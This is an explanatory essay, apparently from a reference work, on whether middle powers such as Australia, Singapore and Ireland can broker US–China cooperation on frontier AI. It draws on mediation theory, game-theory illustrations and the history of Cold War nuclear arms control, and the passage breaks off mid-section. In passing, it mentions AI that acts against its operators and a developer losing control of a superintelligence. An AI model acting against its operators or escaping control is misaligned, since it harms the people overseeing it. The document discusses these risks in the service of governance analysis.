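# Middle powers as brokers between the United States and China on advanced AI: Australia's role and the record so far

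## What brokering between Washington and Beijing means

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The dangers people associate with these systems, such as automated cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and software that acts against its operators' wishes, extend beyond both countries, and many other governments want the two to manage them together. Some of those governments have hosted meetings, circulated draft texts, lent their scientists and organised joint appeals. A third party that helps two others reach an understanding in any of these ways is a broker. Most of the states that have tried to broker on AI are middle powers, meaning countries that have significant diplomatic or economic influence but are not superpowers.

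### Why these two governments

Developers need enormous computing power to train and run frontier models, and most of it is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead of location and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by the group's median estimate may supply a third of China's total.

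On chips alone, China is a distant second to the United States, and the rest of the world combined holds more than China does. The two countries are much closer in their number of models. South Korea's science ministry, whose figures appear in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures probably understate the gap between the top two and everyone else. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in CNA's *US-China AI race* that American and Chinese companies are ahead of all others on model development and "it's not even close".

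Private companies train advanced AI models, but their home governments can stop them. In June 2026, according to Brookings, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until Washington lifted the controls. No foreign government could have done that to an American or Chinese developer, so would-be brokers direct their efforts at Washington and Beijing.

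### What the two could agree on

Proposals for US–China cooperation on AI range from a hotline to a mutual slowdown, and they differ greatly in what each side would have to give up.

A warning channel requires the least of the two governments. Each tells the other when something has gone badly wrong with an AI system, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create one at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. When the summit closed, nobody had said what would count as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece from India, contrasts this with the 1963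 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

Shared testing methods would go further, since each side would have to reveal something about how it tests its own models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest version in which the two governments exchange technical best practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They do not want an arms-control negotiation, and they would exclude export controls and access to US models from the talks. Even this may be more than Trump will accept. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the summit, arguing that the side in the lead has no reason to, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

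Common limits on dangerous capabilities would apply to AI developers. The two governments might agree, for instance, that no company may release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. They have not come close to that, and the nearest step so far concerns military use. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would govern how armed forces use AI but would not limit what the models can do.

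Verified restraint is the most demanding arrangement. Each side would limit its AI development, perhaps by capping or pausing training runs, and would be able to check that the other was doing the same. The standard American objection is that no such verification exists. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the Cold War offered no model, because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). This is a strong objection as a description of the present, but verification is partly a technical problem, and someone other than the two rivals could work on it.

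### Which states are middle powers

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces the term "middle power" to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who described a class of states between the great and the small, each strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the idea after the Second World War to claim a larger part in the new United Nations. Scholars have since proposed thresholds of population and national income but have not agreed on any. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, instead defines middle powers as states that cannot impose their wishes on the world or even on their region, but have enough diplomatic skill and stamina to influence particular issues.

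Carnegie suggests that most of the G20 group of large economies could qualify as middle powers today. Several members would object to that label. India expects to be a great power, Brazil prefers to call itself "major" or "emerging", and France and Britain hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A G20 test would also exclude Switzerland, Norway and Singapore, which are arguably as experienced as any country at hosting talks between others.

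Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle-power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional standing or rules. France and Canada are borderline cases because they have companies that train general-purpose models, Mistral and Cohere, but the estimated computing power used for those models falls below the frontier threshold. On this account, each jurisdiction in the group must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

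For brokering, it is better to define middle powers broadly, as any states of real weight other than the United States and China. The differences among these states matter more than exactly which ones qualify. Australia, Canada and Japan are treaty allies of the United States. Their ministers get a hearing in Washington, but Beijing has an obvious reason to wonder whose message they are carrying. Singapore and India belong to neither side's alliance system and deal with both. Switzerland and Norway have long records as hosts, and Norway is a member of NATO, so a state can build that reputation without being neutral. Evans's condition for credibility is that a middle power be "nobody's deputy sheriff", which is harder for an ally to meet.

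### How a third party can help

Good offices are the lightest form of brokering. The broker supplies a room, an invitation or a way of passing messages, but proposes no terms. Switzerland did this for France and the Algerian independence movement between 1960 and 1962, a case cited in the United Nations *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992).

Mediation begins when the broker joins the talks and puts its own proposals to both sides. In January 1979, Chile and Argentina asked Cardinal Antonio Samoré to mediate in this way in their dispute over the Beagle Channel. In practice, good offices and mediation overlap. In the 1962 talks over West New Guinea, which the Netherlands and Indonesia both claimed, the UN's "moderator" was instructed only to help the parties draft an agenda. But he came to think he could be effective only by working out the agreement itself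 in those same informal sessions.

A broker can also draft a compromise text. In March 1992, Australia gave the governments negotiating the chemical weapons ban a complete one, when their own draft still had many disputed passages. Unlike a mediator, a drafter need not work between two particular rivals. The text goes to every government, and rivals can accept wording from a third country that they would have refused from each other.

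Technical groundwork means settling facts or methods before the political questions. When the World Bank mediated between India and Pakistan over the rivers of the Indus basin, the parties first agreed, in 1952, on working out engineering measures to increase the water supply. The treaty that followed in 1960 provided for such measures. For AI, the equivalent would be a test that Washington and Beijing both trust, or a way to check how a data centre is used without exposing its secrets.

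In the last form, coalition pressure, a group of states publicly makes a demand and tries to make it hard to refuse. In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the European Union in a joint call for controls on frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the states behind it as all "arguably" middle powers. The pressure can also be economic. A proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), would let AI companies into the coalition's combined markets only if they passed safety tests before release and submitted to independent audits.

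The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) makes the parties' consent a condition of mediation, and the handbook applies the same rule to good offices. A coalition doesn't need that consent, which makes it attractive to states that neither Washington nor Beijing has invited to help. But a government that has just denounced two powers in public may find it harder to serve as their discreet go-between a month later. The UN guidance tells mediators to keep public criticism of the parties to a minimum.

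Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and what they agree can commit them. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics, retired generals or company scientists. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials usually attending in a personal capacity. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites as an example of track 1.5 a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought together serving officials and military officers with think-tank experts. Its example of track 2 is the unofficial contact between Israelis and Palestinians that grew into the Oslo Accords of 1993.

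Unofficial tracks let people float an idea without committing a government to it, and keep meeting when their governments have stopped. But the same separation from government means that a discussion no official hears about improves only the participants' understanding. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) say such dialogues do best with some connection to official policy, through what practitioners call transfer mechanisms, such as a confidential memo, a briefing, or a participant who goes back to a ministry and repeats what he heard.

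### Brokering and securing access

Much current writing on middle powers and AI is about a different goal, which is to avoid dependence on foreign models. If a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces run on American or Chinese models, a foreign government can cut off access, as every foreign customer saw briefly when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026. Brookings therefore urges Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to pool enough capacity and bargaining power to keep a choice of suppliers. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts guaranteed access to frontier models first on its list for middle powers. Schwab and colleagues observe that much domestic AI policy in these countries aims at a fair share of the benefits, and that for many governments this is the more pressing half of the question.

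These are reasonable goals, but achieving them would improve a country's own supply of chips and models, whereas successful brokering changes how the United States or China acts. A summit can serve both purposes, and communiqués often don't separate them, so it is easy to mistake an investment deal for diplomacy.

The two aims can also conflict. The UN guidance says a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome. Almost every middle power has one here, because it buys American AI, uses free Chinese models, supplies chip-making equipment or may join the rival groupings that Washington and Beijing have set up. A government bargaining for access to American models has a reason not to push hard for American restraint.

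### How to tell whether a broker mattered

Hosts tend to judge a meeting by who came and what they issued at the end. A stricter scale has four levels:

1. Both powers attend.
2. Both sign.
3. At least one of them changes its policy.
4. The change would not have come without the broker.

Attending a meeting commits a great power to very little, and it may send a delegation mainly to watch the other. Signing a declaration commits it to more, though how much depends on the text, and both governments can sign a sufficiently vague one without being obliged to do anything. A policy change is something an outsider could in principle identify, such as a new rule for developers, an order to the armed forces, a budget or a working procedure. These levels need not come in order, since a government can refuse to sign a text and still adopt part of it at home.

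The fourth level is a claim about what would have happened without the broker, and the usual evidence is a poor guide to it. Great powers often accept a broker when they already want a deal. The UN guidance lists the main parties' openness to trying to negotiate as the first and most important sign that mediation might work, and it calls their political will the determining factor for success. Brokers will therefore be involved disproportionately in agreements that were already likely, so their involvement does not show that they caused the agreement.

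The warning channel of September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in New York days before the summit. The Tribune reported that their talks lasted about eight hours, and CNA reported that the American side proposed the channel. No third country served as official broker. If the two men had held the same talks in Geneva or Singapore, the host could have claimed credit for the channel, and an observer who had only the communiqué would have had trouble disproving the claim.

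Secrecy also makes brokering hard to document. According to the UN handbook, even after a settlement, parties and mediators are often reluctant to put on record more than a general outline of how they reached it. The archives on recent AI talks are closed, and most of the participants are still in office.

Several kinds of evidence can suggest that a broker made a difference, though none of it proves so. The evidence is strong if one of the powers had refused a step on the record, then took it soon after the broker made a new proposal. It also helps if the broker's wording survives into the final text, if the two governments had no working channel of their own at the time, or if officials from the powers, who have little reason to flatter a smaller country, later credit the broker. A broker may also have brought forward by a year, or made more precise, an agreement that the two powers would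 have reached in some form anyway. Its contribution then depends on whether the earlier date or better wording would have come without it.

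## Why a weaker state might move two stronger ones

Few middle powers could make a threat that would worry Washington or Beijing. A broker without that power can instead change what each side believes about the other, make a concession easier to defend at home, supply a draft agreement, make an agreement easier to verify, or make refusing one more damaging. Whether any of these could work depends on why the two powers are racing.

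### Racing from fear and racing to win

States that race only because they fear being left behind face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, is an assurance problem. For the sake of argument, they accept the view of those who favor racing that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they reason, a rival has grounds to attack the project before it is finished, the developer risks losing control of something stronger than any army, and the few people in charge could escape every domestic check. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody built such a system. Katzke and Futerman do not defend the assumption of a decisive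 military advantage, so a government that expects smaller or more gradual gains from AI need not accept their conclusion.

The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each entry is what one government gets, given its own choice and the other's, and higher is better.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a government thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. A government that thinks the chances are even expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

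A broker whose reports are right 80% of the time can change the government's choice. Out of 100 such situations, the other side holds back in 50, and the broker correctly reports restraint in 40 of them. In the 50 where the other side races, the broker wrongly reports restraint in 10. A report of restraint is therefore true 40 times out of 50, and hearing one raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. Holding back is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the government holds back. If the broker always reported restraint, it would be right in 50 of the 100 situations, which would leave p at 0.5 and the government still racing.

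With the same accuracy, even the honest broker's report of restraint changes a government's choice only if the government started with p between 1/3 and 2/3. If p was lower, the report is not enough to make the government hold back, and if p was higher, it would have held back anyway. The other government makes the same calculation, so the broker has to be credible to both.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would be the better choice at every value of p, and no report could change that. Remarks by American officials have suggested both games. David Sacks's complaint that "we can't verify" fits an assurance problem, while Trump's remark that the side in the lead has no reason to open up sounds more like the view of a government that expects to win.

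### Changing the payoffs

A broker can also try to change the payoffs. Suppose outside inspectors would catch a cheat early enough for the side holding back to start again before it fell far behind. If that raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold in the illustration would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Katzke and Futerman put most of their hope in such verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. Today's frontier AI does not seem to meet them, since the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to banks and hospitals.

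Raising the cost of refusal changes the other row of the table, which holds the payoffs for racing. If a coalition of middle powers closed its markets to companies from any country that raced, and this took 1 off both racing payoffs, the threshold would fall to 1/3. A government that saw an even chance of the other holding back would then hold back without any reassurance. But the coalition might struggle to make the penalty large enough, and to keep it in place once Washington or Beijing began to retaliate.

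Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, argues that governments in a crisis often want a mediator because some concessions make sense as foreign policy but are hard to defend at home. The mediator can make it less clear who was responsible for a disappointing result, or give a compromise respectable outside support. An American president who has promised to share nothing with Beijing might find it easier to accept a testing method published in Singapore than the same method from a Chinese ministry.

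A concession can also be dangerous in itself if the other side takes it, gives nothing back and uses it later. Buzard and Horne (2024), in *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, show formally that fear of this can stop two distrustful parties from making the concessions that would show they are serious. They explore how a mediator might help by guaranteeing that each side delivers what it promised. On AI, a third country might hold both sides' test results and release them only once it had both.

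A draft from a third country helps when two governments both want an agreement but cannot settle on its terms. "Holding back" is a single row in the table, but in a real agreement the parties would have to define which models the limits covered, how to measure those models and when the limits began. Both governments might be able to accept any of several definitions, and the draft gives them one to settle on. Australia did this kind of work for the Cambodian settlement.

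### What the broker has to know

In the illustration, a government that intends to race still does better if the other holds back, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It will therefore promise restraint, both to the other government and to a broker, whether or not it means it. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove a general result of this kind for crisis bargaining. If a go-between knows only what the two sides choose to tell it, it can bring about only outcomes they could have reached by talking directly. This holds whether the go-between is neutral or biased, because if one side would believe the go-between, the other has a reason to lie to it.

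Fey and Ramsay make an exception for games in which the parties mainly need to coordinate, where a go-between can help even without knowledge of its own. An agreement on AI would involve some coordination, over timing and wording for instance, so a broker might still help with that. But their result gives reason to doubt that a broker could reassure Beijing about American intentions by repeating what Americans have said.

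Their example of a mediator with something to add is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He brought American intelligence and the results of war games, which gave both governments evidence that neither would gain from a war. A middle power has no comparable intelligence on frontier AI, but it can produce some evidence. Its scientists can test Chinese models that anyone may download, and American models if the companies give them access. They may also be able to learn something from chip shipments or satellite pictures of data centres.

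### Whether the broker should be a friend or a neutral

A well-informed broker still has to be believed. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) concludes that a neutral broker would not be believed when carrying out the common task of persuading a government to make a concession because its opponent will otherwise fight.

In Kydd's model, one side is content with how things stand but does not know whether its opponent is willing to go to war. A mediator has some private information about this. If the mediator says the opponent is tough, the contented side makes a bigger offer, and war becomes less likely. If the mediator says the opponent is bluffing, the offer shrinks and the risk of war rises. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say "tough", and a sensible government will ignore the advice. The mediator has a reason to admit that the opponent is bluffing only if it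 also wants the contented side to get good terms. This bias must not be so strong that the mediator would advise against a concession the contented side would want to make. The minimum bias rises in proportion to the harm the mediator would suffer from a war.

Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that the Russian warnings were credible because Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate,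 although he cites a study that disputes both Russia's sympathy and the importance of the invasion threat.

When the task is to build trust, however, Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a biased mediator fails if it has only one chance to reassure both sides. His earlier working paper, *The Honest Broker* (2005), explains why. Each side may be trustworthy, with payoffs like those in the illustration, or untrustworthy, and so prefer to cheat a partner who cooperates. The mediator has some evidence about each side and speaks to each in private. A mediator who wants only cooperation will vouch for both sides whatever its evidence, like the broker who always reports restraint. A mediator who favours one side can be trusted to tell that side the truth about the other, because it does not want its friend cheated. But the other side cannot trust what the mediator says about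 its friend, because the mediator would be happy to see its friend cheat.

A mediator who would rather have no deal than see either side exploited can reassure both. In the 2006 version, such a mediator cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and does not find conflict too damaging. A reputation can make up for limited bias or indifference, because a mediator who vouches for a side that cheats may not be asked to mediate again. Kydd contrasts the Scandinavian countries, whose diplomats have a national reputation to protect, with President Bill Clinton, who at the Camp David talks of 2000 had much to gain from one success and little prospect of another such chance.

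The two results have different implications for an ally such as Australia. If Canberra told Washington that China would walk away from a testing agreement unless the Americans dropped a particular demand, Washington would have some reason to believe it, because Australia would normally prefer the American position to prevail. Washington could also trust an Australian report that China was keeping its side of a bargain. Beijing has much less reason to believe Australia if it said the United States was holding back, since Australia might well be content if China slowed down alone.

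This is a problem because an ally's best information is likely to be about its own ally. Kydd sees the same problem in Haig, whose long dealings with British officials made him a good judge of whether they would fight but useless to the Argentines.

Both powers may find Singapore easier to believe, but neutrality alone would not make it credible. If Singapore did not care how the race turned out and wanted only a signed agreement, Kydd's argument would count against it too. Both governments need to think that Singapore would be worse off if either gained the upper hand by cheating. That is plausible for a small trading state that deals with both, and Singapore's repeated meetings on AI safety also give it a reputation to lose. Acceptance on one subject would not automatically carry over to another. Stroup (2026) argues in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* that mediators build legitimacy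 within particular relationships and do not hold it as a fixed attribute.

Australia might be able to influence both powers partly because it is a democracy. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues propose that democracies make more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose a lie. This would give Beijing a reason to believe Canberra regardless of whose side Canberra is on. That reason would be weaker for AI than for a border dispute, since much of what a broker knew would be classified or commercially secret.

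Kydd's condition about the cost of conflict poses a problem for any government that treats AI as a threat to human survival. If the government says publicly that AI is such a threat, both powers can infer that it would welcome almost any agreement to slow down. They may then wonder whether it would report seeing one of them cheat.

### Evidence from wars and crises

The statistical research on mediation is about armed conflict. Wallensteen and Svensson (2014) reviewed it in *Talking peace* and saw considerable progress in understanding the conditions under which mediation helps to end wars. This is a narrower claim than saying mediation works, and the findings support that caution.

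Mediated disputes end in agreement more often. Kydd cites Barbara Walter's study of civil wars, which found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator. He also cites William Dixon's study of 640 disputes between states since the Second World War, which linked mediation to less escalation and a greater chance of peaceful settlement. Svensson and Lundgren (2015) also report in *Patterns of Peacemaking* that mediation makes a peaceful settlement more likely in the short term.

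The longer-term results are less encouraging. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps the parties settle but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. He argues that a mediator adds artificial incentives to sign, which fade as the mediator's influence wanes, while the parties' own demands keep changing. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise the pattern as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years after a crisis and a higher risk in the long run. They also cite an earlier study by Suzanne Werner that found no effect on how long peace lasts.

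The mediator's methods also matter. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three of them in crises from the same period: facilitation, which is close to good offices; formulation, in which the mediator proposes terms; and manipulation, in which it offers rewards or threatens penalties. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements, and facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. Lindsay Reid found a similar pattern in civil wars, according to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*. Material power helped most in getting agreements signed, but agreements lasted more than twice as long when the mediator had what Reid calls credibility leverage. A middle power has little to threaten the United States or China with, so it is better placed to help an agreement last than to pressure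 them into one.

Some evidence suggests that mediators who only carry messages help less than other mediators. Fey and Ramsay describe an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues in which 212 students at the University of Maryland simulated a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only pass on messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one who could change the payoffs. Both kinds of mediator made agreement more likely, but only those who could change the payoffs left the players better off and shortened the crisis. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984. Mediation that only conveyed information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation did.

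Mediators seem much more likely to succeed when they have their own information about the parties. In a 2008 study by Burcu Savun, which Fey and Ramsay report, the predicted chance of successful mediation was 1.4% when the mediator had no independent information about the parties and 39.7% when it had a lot. Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the countries in dispute. Those ties may also give a mediator influence, so knowledge probably accounts for only part of the gap.

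### Selection effects

Apart from the student experiment, these studies compare disputes in which the parties chose mediation with disputes in which they did not. The two groups may have differed from the start, and *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) shows that this selection effect can bias the results in either direction.

He gives President Jimmy Carter, who brokered the 1978 Camp David Accords between Israel and Egypt, as an example of a mediator who gets too much credit. The two countries had fought repeatedly and knew the harm war did. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had already taken the risk of visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and both leaders wanted to know that success was possible before they agreed to such a public meeting. Carter was therefore mediating between governments that were already close to peace. In the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to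 2002, by contrast, a series of mediators failed before South Africa succeeded. Any mediator would have struggled with seven states and several rebel groups fighting, so the failures are weak evidence about whether mediation helps in general.

Beardsley addressed this by modelling how the parties came to accept a mediator together with what happened afterwards. In this model, the type of mediator and the balance of power between the parties mattered, though they had seemed irrelevant in simpler analyses. Mediation still appeared effective, especially when well-resourced mediators used every tactic they had and the parties were not using the talks to stall. Stalling is a real worry on AI, because a country that is behind could use negotiations to catch up and one that is ahead could use them to delay binding rules.

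Even a perfect estimate from this research would apply only partly to a technology race. Countries at war suffer losses every day, which gives them a reason to settle, whereas two countries racing to build better AI expect to gain from each new model and mostly risk harms that have not happened yet. Observers can usually see whether a ceasefire is holding, but a government could agree to limit training runs and secretly break the limit. Kydd also points out that many of the mediators in one of the samples he draws on were great powers that may have been pressing their own allies with rewards and threats. Here the great powers are the parties, so average success rates from past crises probably overstate what Australia or Singapore could achieve.

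Beardsley's finding about relapse may apply to AI better than the other findings do. If agreements fail because the parties' demands change after they sign, agreements on AI would be especially hard to sustain, since a limit that suited both sides at signing could be out of date within a year.

### Swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a theory specific to AI about "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Tran argues that because nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, regulators have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly why the medicines work. Authority then shifts towards whoever runs procedures that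 others trust, so two rivals that cannot check each other's claims about AI might accept a third country's certificate.

The paper describes the strategies of three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. After the United States began restricting exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on different subjects and publishing governance guidelines that others can adopt, beginning with its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019. India tries to reframe the discussion. Tran credits it with using its 2023 G20 presidency to shift attention from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and with getting similar language into later negotiations.

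The waivers are the only case here in which one of the two powers clearly changed what it did. But Seoul was bargaining for its own companies. It did not carry a proposal between Washington and Beijing or make either of them more careful with AI. The waivers were also fragile, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw them. Tran shows that industry groups took up Singapore's framework and that certain phrases spread in India's case, but neither is evidence that Singapore or India changed an American or Chinese rule on AI.

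Tran claims in the abstract that these states "broker convergence across competing governance regimes". This is more than the cases support, because they show that the governments are active and well placed but not that they have influence. Tran is more careful in the conclusion, describing the study as an initial exploration, offering no full causal theory, and not claiming that a well-connected state necessarily has leverage.

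Hedging is also in tension with brokering. In Kydd's models, a mediator is credible because the parties know what it wants, whereas a hedging state deliberately leaves them unsure. Strategic ambiguity may have served South Korea well in its dealings over chips, but it could make Seoul's assurances about another country's restraint harder to trust. Certification is the more promising part of Tran's theory, because a state that runs its own tests has information that neither power gave it. If Washington and Beijing both acted on the results of a test run in Singapore or Seoul, that would count as influence, but Tran reports no such case.

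## Neutral and non-aligned states in nuclear arms control, 1958 to 1988

Tran's idea of a third country whose tests two rivals would both accept has a partial precedent in nuclear arms control. Between 1958 and 1988, several states outside the two Cold War blocs tried to influence American and Soviet policy on the spread and testing of nuclear weapons. They drafted resolutions, proposed a compromise, helped design a network to detect tests, and offered to monitor a halt to testing. American and Soviet archives have since at least partly opened, so historians can compare what these states hoped for with what officials in Washington and Moscow told one another.

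### Ireland's resolutions

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was close to acquiring them. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, thought general disarmament was not yet achievable and proposed a smaller step, in which countries with nuclear weapons would stop supplying them to others and countries without them would not develop any.

The US State Department called Aiken's proposal "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The main problem was that the United States wanted to reassure its NATO allies after the Soviet launch of Sputnik by sharing nuclear weapons with them, and the proposal seemed to rule that out. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which said only that more nuclear states would make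 the world more dangerous. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned countries abstained, so Ireland, a neutral state, had the support of only one superpower.

Aiken brought his plan back to the UN every year. *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll for the Wilson Center, describes how Irish diplomats cultivated the deputy head of the American mission to the UN to find wording Washington could tolerate. At home, opposition politicians complained that a tiny country was annoying its friends over something that was none of its business. Ireland's deputy prime minister also wrote a critique of the plan in January 1961.

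The breakthrough came later that year, after John F. Kennedy had replaced Dwight Eisenhower as president. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (Ronan, 1961) describes the draft that the Irish took to New York, which would have had the nuclear powers promise not to "give" weapons to other states. The final version asked them not to relinquish control of their weapons, which still allowed American warheads in allied countries under American custody. Ireland also decided against co-sponsoring a Swedish draft that NATO members would have resisted, and it got round French objections by having the General Assembly adopt the text without a counted vote. The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December 1961, as a junior member of the Irish delegation recalls in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*.

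Seven years of negotiation followed, mostly between the major powers. Ireland stayed out of the detailed drafting because Aiken thought the nuclear states had to settle the provisions themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 kept the basic exchange from his resolutions, and the negotiators invited him to be the first to sign it.

Ireland clearly reached the second level of the scale, since both superpowers accepted the 1961 text. It may also have helped to change American policy. Washington had refused the idea on the record and then accepted it after a new Irish draft, as one would expect if a broker had mattered. But a new president had taken office in between, and the new draft no longer threatened the plans that had caused the refusal. O'Driscoll credits Aiken with persuading the Kennedy administration, but also writes that the political will emerged in Washington only after Eisenhower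 had left office. Aiken believed that a treaty served both superpowers' interests and that only they could make one. He probably helped more by offering them workable terms than by persuading them to want a treaty.

### The eight-nation memorandum

The 1961 resolution went to a new disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. Eight members belonged to neither bloc: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The committee also took up a ban on nuclear tests, which the superpowers had been discussing since 1958. Western governments wanted an international network of control posts on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government regarded the posts as a cover for spying.

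On 16 April 1962 the eight submitted a joint memorandum suggesting that monitoring should rely on national observation posts instead. They described it as a set of new thoughts to get the negotiators moving, not a blueprint for a treaty. Both sides could easily praise it because it was vague about whether a country would have to admit inspectors after a suspicious event. The Soviet delegate accepted national posts as a basis for a solution, according to United Nations records of the test-ban subcommittee. Britain's delegate told the full committee that the memorandum should provide the bridge between the two sides.

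Neither side moved far towards the other. One Western delegate asked his Soviet counterpart when Moscow had ever shown any willingness to negotiate on the memorandum. The Americans were no more forthcoming. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, US diplomats reported that for four weeks they had addressed all their statements on a test ban primarily to the memorandum, but had "carefully hedged" them to avoid giving up any part of the American position. They evidently did not want to appear to ignore the eight, and could avoid this through careful speeches.

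The United States and the Soviet Union remained only a few on-site inspections a year apart. According to *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), an interview with the American physicist Frank von Hippel, the United States wanted at least five or six, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. Kennedy was under pressure from military chiefs, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under pressure from hardliners. In 1963 the two governments and Britain gave up on agreeing a number and banned tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest.

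The treaty therefore avoided the problem that the memorandum was meant to solve. A speaker in a United Nations debate conceded that the negotiators had not used the memorandum quite as its sponsors intended, but said it had "certainly unfrozen the situation". It gave the two sides a common text to argue over, and the General Assembly endorsed its approach in November 1962. On the scale, the eight rank between attendance and signature. The American telegram is evidence against ranking them higher, at least for Washington in the spring of 1962.

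### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The dispute over inspections arose partly because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. If foreign seismologists could not identify an event on Soviet territory, inspectors would have to visit the site to rule out a secret test. Better identification would leave fewer doubtful events, and so fewer inspections to negotiate.

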